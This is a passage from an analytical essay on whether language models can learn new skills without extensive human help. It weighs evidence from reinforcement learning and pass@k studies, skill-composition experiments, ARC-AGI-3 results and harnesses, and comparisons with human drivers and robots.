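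A correlation between scores before and after instruction tuning is weak evidence for a limit on what tuning can teach. Pupils' marks before and after a year of chemistry also correlate, because stronger pupils tend to stay ahead, but all of them may have learned a lot. The correlation fits the view that tuning adds little, which many other researchers share, but it would also appear if tuning improved every task by a similar amount.

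### Context-directed extrapolation

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) turn these findings into a general account of how language models solve tasks, which they call context-directed extrapolation. In this account, a model has priors, the expectations it formed in training, and the context in the prompt determines which of them the model extends to the case at hand. They reject both the idea that models only repeat likely text and the idea that models reason as well as a capable person.

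The researchers' main example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". LLaMA 3 70B, a base model, continues with 12. The usual answer is 11, so the model must infer from the two examples that it should add an extra 1, and apply that to new numbers. According to the researchers, the model already learned addition and small variations on it from its training text, and the examples direct it to the right variation.

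They use a scale from educational research, which runs from Remember through Understand and Apply to Create, to describe how far this gets a model. Understanding parts of speech, for example, means explaining what a verb is and recognising familiar ones. Applying that knowledge would mean working out the parts of speech in an unknown language. They think models reach Understand but not Apply.

Their evidence comes mostly from familiar tasks with an unfamiliar twist. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 35 is 62, but in base nine, which carries at nine instead of ten, it is 63. The method is the same, yet models did noticeably worse in base nine, though still better than chance. Another test involved spotting social blunders, such as a guest saying she dislikes apple pie just before the host serves it. The best models, versions of Flan-T5 (released in 2022), scored 0.4, while children aged nine to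 eleven scored 0.82.

Bonial and colleagues predict that rewording the context while keeping the task the same should change a model's results more than disrupting the cue that selects the prior while keeping the surface form. As worded, this is puzzling, because if cues drive performance, disrupting the cue should do the most damage. Their second prediction is clearer: when the relevant priors are weak or ambiguous, a model's results on Apply-level tests should vary widely, even if it remembers and understands the material well.

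To its credit, the paper also states what would count against its account, which would be "incomplete" if a model kept up Apply-level performance in a context altered to rule out its training priors. The account covers only language models that work with text alone. It excludes agents, models with tools and hybrids of language models and other kinds of program, because extra memory, feedback and computation can change what a system can do.

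### Whether reasoning models meet the falsifier

Bonial and colleagues count solving a new, unseen problem with previously learned information as Apply. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro did this when it dropped the usual approach to Erdős problem 1196, and OpenAI's model did it with the unit distance conjecture. A model that stops at Understand probably could not have produced either proof.

The test that would falsify the account is stricter. Someone would have to change the context deliberately, by renaming the objects in a problem, reversing an assumption or adding a misleading example, and see whether the model still succeeds. A proof of an open problem is a single success and doesn't show how robust the ability is. Some of the systems could also run programs, and the account doesn't cover systems that can.

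It is also unclear what would rule out training priors. If training priors include general techniques such as addition or algebraic number theory, no test could exclude them, for a model or a person, so nothing could meet the falsifier. If they include only ready-made methods for the kind of problem being solved, the best of the 2026 proofs come close to meeting it.

The researchers say little about models trained to reason, but they count expectations that come from post-training as priors. So if reinforcement learning taught a model a new method, its later use of the method would count as extrapolation from a prior. Such a case therefore couldn't refute their account, but the account also becomes less relevant to premise 2, because a system that gains new priors through practice is learning. Experiments are needed to determine whether reinforcement learning does teach models new methods.

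### Sharpening and pass@k

Researchers usually compare a model before and after training by how often it gets a problem right in one attempt. That can be misleading. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.01 the model looks hopeless, but with 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of finding the answer.

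| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from 1% to 50%, the model could already solve it occasionally before the training. The training may only have made it choose the right approach more often, which researchers call sharpening.

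Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, it has an 80% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest, because it now always uses an approach that fails there. Its expected score rises from 1% to 40% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 92% to 50% with 256 attempts per problem, if one correct attempt is enough to count as solving it.

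Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Across mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score at 256 attempts.

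Because 128 attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes hit the right number by accident, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 only rarely, and for 24 of those it produced at least one sound argument. The programming results showed the same trend, and a wrong program hardly ever passes a full set of tests by chance.

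They also checked whether the trained model's answers were new to the base model, by measuring the probability the base model assigned to them. It was about the same as for the more typical of the base model's own answers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the check covered only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model.

This is probably because reinforcement learning can make an approach more common only if the model tries it and it works. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempts provides nothing to reinforce, although these are the problems that need a new approach. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success and the model makes eight attempts at a time, fewer than 1% of the batches will contain a success.

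The limit does not seem to come from the network itself. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. It clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could do the same, including with much more training.

Sharpening can make a model much more useful even if it adds no new abilities. A 92% chance that at least one of 256 answers is right helps only if there is a way to identify the right one. A proof checker provides one for proofs, but most work has no equivalent. The benefit is even clearer in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model can do each one but succeeds with probability only 0.01. It completes the whole task with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, so no realistic number of attempts will help. If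 training raises the probability of success at each step to 0.9, the chance of completing the task rises to 12%.

### Learning to combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that models gain new skills by combining old ones. They tested this with simple operations on strings of letters. Suppose one operation reverses a word and another doubles every letter, so that applying them in that order turns "cat" into "ttaacc". A model may manage each operation alone and still fail at the combination. The researchers made sure that the model knew the separate operations, then trained it on combinations of them with reinforcement learning.

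The model learned to combine operations in general, and the skill carried over to a different kind of task whose basic operations it had learned but never practised combining. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the same data by next-token prediction, neither effect appeared. They also respond to the curves for repeated attempts. The trained model's lead may shrink on easy problems as attempts increase, but on hard ones it "widens dramatically".

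Other controlled experiments support them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of their operations and reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on new combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* uses chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules and a model whose entire pretraining was known, which addresses the objection that the combinations were already somewhere in the pretraining text. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

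The game Countdown is a test closer to ordinary arithmetic. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the models then solved 68%, 68% and 75% of puzzles with five numbers, and between 41% and 45% of those with six.

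In a second experiment, the researchers removed every puzzle that needed the pattern A/B + C or an extension of it. The smallest model learned to use those patterns anyway. The base model could write such expressions, but it very rarely did so on puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. By the test of realistic attempts, this looks like a gained skill, though the model learned only when to use patterns it could already write.

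The models had trouble with answers that require planning ahead. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, a model has to find 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3). Because it writes from left to right, it must write the first division before it has worked out the bracket. In four-number puzzles, the smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used patterns of this shape and 88% of the time when the division had two numbers on each side. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% and 91%, so the gap narrowed with size.

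Results are less encouraging on *OMEGA*, a benchmark that Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built around Boden's three kinds of creativity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on harder problems of the same type, on combinations of two skills, and on problems that need a different approach.

Training often improved the model's performance on the harder problems. In one set of logic puzzles, it started at 30% and gained 53 points on puzzles more complex than any in its training. On problems that combined two skills, it usually gained about 6 points or fewer, even when it had mastered each skill separately. On problems that required a new approach, its scores were low before training and stayed low, often at zero. In the one setting where the base model had done well, scoring 70%, training lowered the score by 30 points.

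An example shows what the last group of problems demands. The training problems asked for the roots of polynomials that one can solve by trying likely fractions. The test included

*x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0

which has no such root. The trick is to write *x* as *t* − 2/*t*. The first three terms then collapse to *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵, and what remains is a quadratic equation in *t*⁵. Few people would find this unaided either.

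The design makes failure on these problems likely. Training rewarded one tactic a thousand times and no other, and the test then measured whether the model would drop that tactic. The low scores show that narrow practice can entrench a habit, but they don't rule out that a model with broad training can change its approach, as GPT-5.4 Pro did on problem 1196.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports the result that conflicts most directly with Yuan's. The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and gave it arithmetic problems on the numbers 0 to 10, in which results wrap round to 0 after 10 and each problem gives the numbers new names. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it had to find the starting number. The model first learned from worked solutions, some of which went forwards through the steps and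 some backwards.

Reinforcement learning then taught a model that had seen both methods to choose the better one for each problem. Its accuracy on problems of six to nine steps, longer than any in the worked solutions, rose from 47% to about 96%. Models that had seen only one method did not discover the other, and they improved less. Accuracy rose from about 25% to 51% for those that had seen only the backward method, and from 57% to 58% for those that had seen only the forward one.

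The researchers then chained several problems together, so that each answer fed into the next. If the worked solutions had included chains of two, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's results on chains of three to five. If they had included no chains, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is "in tension with" the finding that reinforcement learning alone can teach composition.

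### Why the experiments disagree

The answer depends partly on what the models practised. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared practice on single operations with practice on sequences. In one sequence, the model must start with the list 1, 2, 3, insert a 4, delete the first item and insert a 5. Models of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters that had practised single operations gained little on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Those that had practised sequences improved on them and did about as well as the others on single operations. OMEGA's model practised only separate skills, while Yuan's practised combinations.

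| Experiment | Size of models | Practice with rewards | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | Whole puzzles | Clear gains |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Separate skills | Little gain |
| He and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | Separate skills | Little gain |
| He and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | Sequences | Clear gains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, chains shown first | 1.5 billion | Chains | Clear gains |
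| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, no chains shown | 1.5 billion | Chains | No gain |

This doesn't explain the last row, where the model did practise chains. The reason there is probably that the model almost never got a chain right, so there was almost nothing to reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar experiment that fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on combinations of four string operations. After a warm-up with examples of combinations, the model was already at about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

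Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a mathematical version. For each step a model might choose, they define the ratio

P(success | it chooses the step) / P(success | it does not)

In their simplified model of training, reinforcement learning makes the step more common if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below. Suppose choosing the right first step raises the chance of a correct final answer from 1% to 10%. The ratio is 10, and the language model learns the step quickly. But if the language model is so weak that it gets the later steps wrong whatever it does first, the ratio is close to 1 and it learns almost nothing, even though the step was right.

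Both sides can be correct. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the model occasionally succeeds without help. Otherwise, somebody has to provide a few examples or easier problems first. So whether a model can learn a skill depends partly on how good the base model is.

### From small models to frontier models

That dependence limits what we can learn from these experiments about the leading models. A positive result from a small model shows that a mechanism exists, and there is little reason to think that a larger model would lose it. A negative result is weaker evidence about larger models. Suppose a small model solves a kind of problem once in 100,000 attempts and a larger one solves it once in 100. If training uses batches of eight attempts, 0.008% of the small model's batches will contain a success, compared with about 8% of the larger model's, so the same method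 could fail completely with the small model and work well with the larger one.

The amount of training differs too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 1,024 problems for reinforcement learning, and each run took two or three hours on at most four chips. Leading developers can do far more training, on many kinds of problem at once. Their models may still need some initial success for reinforcement learning to build on, but models that start out more capable will have that success on many more problems.

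The direct test would be to count how many attempts the base model behind one of the 2026 proofs needs to find that proof. Outsiders can't do this because the leading companies don't release those base models. A long search with the base model might conceivably have found a proof shorter than a page, such as the one for problem 1196. It is very hard to believe that such a search could have found OpenAI's 62-page proof about equations in fractions, because the chance of getting every step right falls so quickly with length. If the base model could not have found that proof in any realistic number of attempts, the finished model has gained an ability, even if the base model could have taken each step on its own.

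## Learning an unfamiliar task quickly

In the reinforcement learning experiments, a model needed hundreds or thousands of practice problems to learn even a small new skill, whereas a person can often learn an unfamiliar game in a few minutes. This difference matters for premise 2 because somebody has to arrange extensive practice, while a system that learns from a handful of tries can cope with situations nobody prepared it for.

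### Having a skill and acquiring one

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of AI mostly measured the wrong thing. A program's rating at chess shows how well it plays chess, but developers can buy almost any level of skill at a single task with enough practice data or enough hand-written rules. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, which is how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Without its finer details, his formula is the average, over a range of tasks, of

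skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system practised on, and is zero if the simplest method that works during practice also works in the test. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning.

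Suppose two systems learn a new card game and both win 80% of their matches against the same opponents. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but system A takes in 10 more units while learning and system B takes in 990. The formula's numerator is the same for both, so A is 1,000/20 = 50 times as efficient, even though their win rates are equal. If it turned out that A had spent years on similar card games and started with 490 units, its total would be 500, and it would be only twice as efficient as B.

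Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them through the length of the shortest computer program for a solution, and no general method finds that length. So a practical test has to keep priors roughly equal and measure experience more simply. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions the definition itself, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that intelligence reduces to it. A system that learned slowly but already had thousands of skills could also be very capable.

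### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet published a test, ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Base models did badly on this test, and the newest ones still did in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Models trained to reason did far better on both this test and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

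The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that some of that improvement came from practice. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model's reasoning still matched the numbers to the colours ARC uses, so its training had probably included a lot of ARC data. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the ones it solved. In Chollet's terms, this would increase the model's priors, but the higher score would look like faster learning.

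ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between moves. The player is not told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the hidden games were designed to differ from the 25 that anyone can play online.

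In one of the public games, ls20, the player sees a maze from above. It contains a small block and a framed square with a pattern inside, and there is another pattern in the corner of the screen. A newcomer's first few minutes might go like this:

1. Pressing keys shows that four of them move the block, and that a bar gets shorter with each move.
2. The block passes over an odd-looking tile, and the pattern in the corner turns.
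3. The block reaches the framed square but can't get in.
4. The player notices that the two patterns are the same except for their rotation, and guesses that they have to match.
5. The player goes back over the tile until they do match, enters the square, and finishes the level.

In later levels, the player also has to change the pattern in other ways and refill the bar. The player loses one of three lives when the bar runs out. Someone pressing keys at random would finish the first level about once in 355 tries. That is acceptable for a tutorial level, but the foundation's general limit is one success in 10,000 tries.

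The scoring compares the number of actions with what people needed. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for a level is the count of a fairly good player, for example the third best of five who finished. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, the AI's score for the level is

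min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so an AI that matched the baseline on the first three and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

Because the baseline comes from players who did well, an ordinary person scores much less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the human testers averaged 48%. The score also doesn't account for the time an AI takes to think between moves, which is unlimited, or for its prior knowledge.

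### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

In March the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. It also lists three common failures from 160 replays, including "True Local Effect, False World Model". A player who made this mistake in ls20 might see that the tile turns the pattern but never connect the pattern with the exit.

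A much simpler program had already got further on an early version of the test. The program in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) kept a map of the screens it had seen and used it to explore systematically. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels without any learning, far more than the language models of the time. A program that searches for long enough can finish a level without understanding it, which is a reason to count actions as well as finished levels.

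By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, in this case a harness that suited OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises further results that the test's organisers announced on 4 December.

| Model | Date of score | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
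|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. The 30% for Sol is OpenAI's own estimate, from a note on its scorecard that the Hacker News user intenex quotes. Each column still shows a very large improvement from Sol to Astra, from 7.8% to 62.7% in one and from about 30% to 99.9% in the other.

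Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but it cost much more per game. Its best run with the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. The human testers were paid at most $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 a game.

The December announcement also covered a competition for open-source systems that must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. In the ARC-AGI-2 part, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. People build these systems for the test, so their scores are weaker evidence of learning without human help than the scores of general-purpose models.

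*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a Chinese open-source model on one graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files for later use. The system does not train any weights on the test games, so it learns about each game only by playing it. But Frieder supplied the routine for learning, and attributes the result to many separate design and training choices.

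### Working memory or human help

At each move, a language model has only the information about earlier moves that the harness sends it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move. In July, OpenAI also found that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is only enough for about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each.

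The provider adapter keeps the model's reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces its older part with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has a strong case that this is only a matter of memory. It uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, and they contain nothing about the games. A human tester who forgot the plan after every key press would also do badly, but that wouldn't mean the person couldn't learn.

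The foundation defends the standard harness by arguing that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". It had paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried these harnesses on other games. On a variant of one of these other games, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another it left the score at 0%. The foundation takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, although the harness did help a great deal with one game it wasn't built for.

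The Duke harness was also largely a memory aid. It let the model write small programs to search a record of what had already happened. In December, Alexis Fox, one of its creators, and co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track for a similar approach.

A better argument for the standard harness is that deciding what to write down is part of learning. A person with a poor memory and a notepad can still learn a game by noting the right things. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness and Gemini 4 Argon only 49.8%, though Gemini did nearly as well as Astra once it had its adapter. Losing their reasoning handicaps models, but some seem to cope with it much better than others.

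It is less clear which part of the adapter produces the benefit. Constantin notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the rest of the conversation in good order.

Other harnesses produce similar jumps. The Strands Agents team reports that its general toolkit for building agents raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Outsiders don't have access to the hidden games, so the higher score presumably comes from the public ones, which are easier.

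The adapter looks much more like working memory than human help. Premise 2 depends on whether people supplied information about the task. OpenAI had no access to the hidden games when it designed its settings, and the model still had to find out what each game was about. What the model learns from the games is kept in the notes and the conversation, while lasting changes to its weights still depend on its developer.

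If people did help, it was more likely earlier, in training. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of its own puzzle games, much as the foundation suspects developers did for ARC-AGI-2. Such training is less useful here because the hidden games are meant to be unlike anything public, but it could still teach a model how to approach an unknown game. That would increase the denominator of Chollet's formula by an amount that outsiders can't measure. The scores therefore show that Astra learns new games in very few moves, but not that it is as efficient as a person in Chollet's full sense.

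### Symbolic world models

ARC Prize noticed that Astra, unusually, turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan moves. In a game called s5i5, for example, it recorded the level and the position of a rotating part as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which describe a situation in explicit facts and rules that a system can manipulate as people do in algebra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI model now makes and uses them. This plausibly explains the improvement. Earlier models identified what single actions did but misunderstood the game as a whole, and a model that writes out the rules can detect when one of them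 is wrong.

Marcus didn't quite say this. He wrote that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that outsiders don't know much about how the system works. His caution is sensible, because a model that understood the games for some other reason would probably also write better notes. Someone could test the explanation by scrambling the shorthand and seeing how far the score falls. Comparing the two harnesses doesn't test it, because the standard one removes all private reasoning, symbolic or not.

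Some independent evidence suggests that symbols help with such puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that uses no neural network and looks for short rules to explain the grids in ARC-AGI-2. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the year before with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

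That combination is the kind of hybrid Marcus usually recommends, with a separate symbolic part that people build. If ARC Prize's description is right, a trained network produced Astra's symbols as text, and nobody programmed the rules of the game. So Marcus may be right that symbolic models are needed, but he may have been too pessimistic about whether language models could learn to make them.

The finding also challenges Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack world models and should not reason in language. But these games are among the easiest worlds to describe in symbols, because they have a limited number of cells and nothing moves until the player does. LeCun's own examples involve roads, kitchens and animals, which are harder to describe that way.

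### Drivers, cats and robots

In his 2022 position paper, LeCun pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He also likes to compare AI with a house cat, and in May 2024 he wrote that before people worry about controlling AI much smarter than humans, they need at least the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a cat. He made a similar argument in November 2026 when he joked about a superintelligence that still can't drive.

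Machines can drive, though. Waymo's cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, and that October the company opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. A teenager who averages 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in 20 hours, so Waymo's cars had driven about 33,000 times as far. Some of that driving was testing rather than learning, and Waymo also relied on detailed maps and special sensors. The comparison resembles Chollet's two systems, which have similar skill but very different amounts of practice. It supports LeCun's point about the speed of learning, but not the statement that AI can't drive. It is also weak evidence about language models, since the cars were not driven by a general-purpose language model.

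Robots have also improved. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a humanoid in a real factory, but a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would fail with about 20 of them. The success rate also measures skill, and judging how efficiently the robot learned would require knowing how much practice and engineering went into it.

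General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. The same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter, so there is still a large gap between learning an abstract game and controlling a body.

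Some failures in that gap have causes other than a failure to learn. For example, the robot may have clumsy hands or no sense of touch. One way to check is to have a person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can clear the table with it, the hardware is good enough and the problem is in the software. People can already do many household chores this way that the robots can't do alone. In a simulation, worn motors and faulty sensors can't explain a failure unless somebody has simulated them.

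Speed is a separate limit. ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player to act, but a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres if a model takes ten seconds to decide to brake. A model could choose the right action and still be too slow to drive. Faster chips or a smaller model would reduce the delay without making the system better at learning.

A shortage of data excuses a system's failure to learn a task only if a person with the same background would need as much data. Developers have trillions of tokens of text but very little recorded experience of robots handling things. LeCun objects to systems needing so much data, so pointing to the shortage of robot data does not answer him.

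Some experiments come closer to isolating learning. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves rings between three pegs and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* rings takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three rings and 31 for five. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University study of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are language models that also take in images and produce movements. The robots could solve small versions of the puzzle but failed as the researchers added rings, while a hybrid system with a symbolic planner did better.

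The rule is the same for any number of rings, so this looks like a failure to learn it. Accumulated errors could explain part of the failure, since a robot that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would finish 7 moves 93% of the time but 31 moves only 73% of the time. But the hybrid did better, and its planner doesn't have to relearn the rule for each new size, which suggests that planning was a large part of the problem.

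### Whether the teenager is a fair comparison

A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours, 4,000 times as long as the 20 hours of driving practice. Outside that practice, the teenager has learned to see, judge distances, read signs and guess what pedestrians will do, and has probably spent many hours as a passenger. Chollet's formula counts all of this as priors, along with whatever evolution contributed. Anyone who discounts Astra's game scores because of its enormous training should discount the teenager's speed in learning to drive for the same reason.

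The final skill levels also differ. New drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, so a person is still a beginner after 20 hours.

Cats are an even weaker example of fast learning. A kitten goes from crawling to leaping within a few months, but much of that ability comes from its evolved body and nervous system. Cats show that an animal can have excellent physical skills without language, but we can't infer from them how quickly a system without those inherited traits should learn. "Smarter than a cat" also has no clear meaning for a model that can prove theorems but lacks a cat's physical skills.

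LeCun agrees that the teenager's years before driving matter, and his research programme tries to give machines something like them. He thinks that what the teenager learned by watching the world helps with driving, but that most of what a language model learns from text doesn't. A fair test would then give the same 20 hours in the car to a teenager and to a machine that has also had a long general education.

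Meta's V-JEPA 2 allows a rough version of that comparison. It trained on a million hours of internet video, about as much as 12 teenagers combined have seen in their waking lives, and 62 hours of robot video, three times the teenager's practice. From this it learned to pick up objects and put them down. Internet video is a poor substitute for a childhood because the system can't act on what it sees, but the teenager still learns a much harder skill from less experience. LeCun is probably right that people still learn physical skills far more efficiently than machines, although counting only the 20 hours of practice makes their advantage look much larger than it is.

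## How much of a model's learning people still do

People need extensive help from others to acquire many of their skills. A teenager learning to drive has an instructor, a syllabus that somebody else wrote, and an examiner to satisfy, and has already had perhaps 12 years of school, or 12,000 hours of teaching at 1,000 hours a year. Premise 2 of the inability argument is that language models cannot acquire skills without extensive human help. Anyone who relies on this premise therefore has to identify some help that models need and people can do without.

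### Six kinds of help

Developers choose the data a model learns from, though models now do much of the sorting. To build FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, developers decided to look for educational value, had a language model grade a sample of pages, and then trained a small classifier to grade the rest. Parents and schools choose material for children too, but children also choose for themselves. Dupoux and colleagues cite research in which infants paid the most attention to moderately complex sequences, which gives them a rough curriculum without a teacher.

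Developers also design the rewards and most of the practice tasks, though a second model can take over part of this work by writing problems or playing the opponent. Teachers do much the same when they set and mark exercises. However, a toddler stacking blocks doesn't need anyone to judge the result, and will often build another tower just out of curiosity.

People set the main goals, and agents choose many of the steps towards them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this division of work at OpenAI, where researchers often run several coding agents at once. The agents write code and run experiments, while people set priorities, assess the results and decide which systems to develop or release. A doctoral student may also get a topic from a supervisor, but most students have goals of their own as well.

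Engineers build the harness, and models can write notes and instructions for themselves inside it. People depend on this kind of help about as much as models do, since nearly everyone works with tools and institutions that others built.

People still check much of what models produce. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that this share rose from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review the code. Tests and proof checkers can replace some of that review. Human learners also get checked; for example, a junior surgeon may operate under supervision for years.

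Finally, someone has to decide when a model should learn. A developer collects new data, starts a training run, tests the result and releases a new version. The clearest difference from human learning is that people can learn without anyone arranging it. A cook who burns the onions, for example, learns from the mistake that evening.

The amount of help is a poor way to compare a model with a pupil. A laboratory with 1,000 staff who each work 2,000 hours a year puts in 2 million hours, about 170 times what the pupil gets, but its model covers far more subjects and can run as many copies at once. Some of the help can also come from other models. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, nobody had to demonstrate the solutions, though people had trained R1 and set up the smaller model's training. If models take over more of this work, a new model could need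 as much help as ever but get very little of it from people.

### Observation, action and the control of learning

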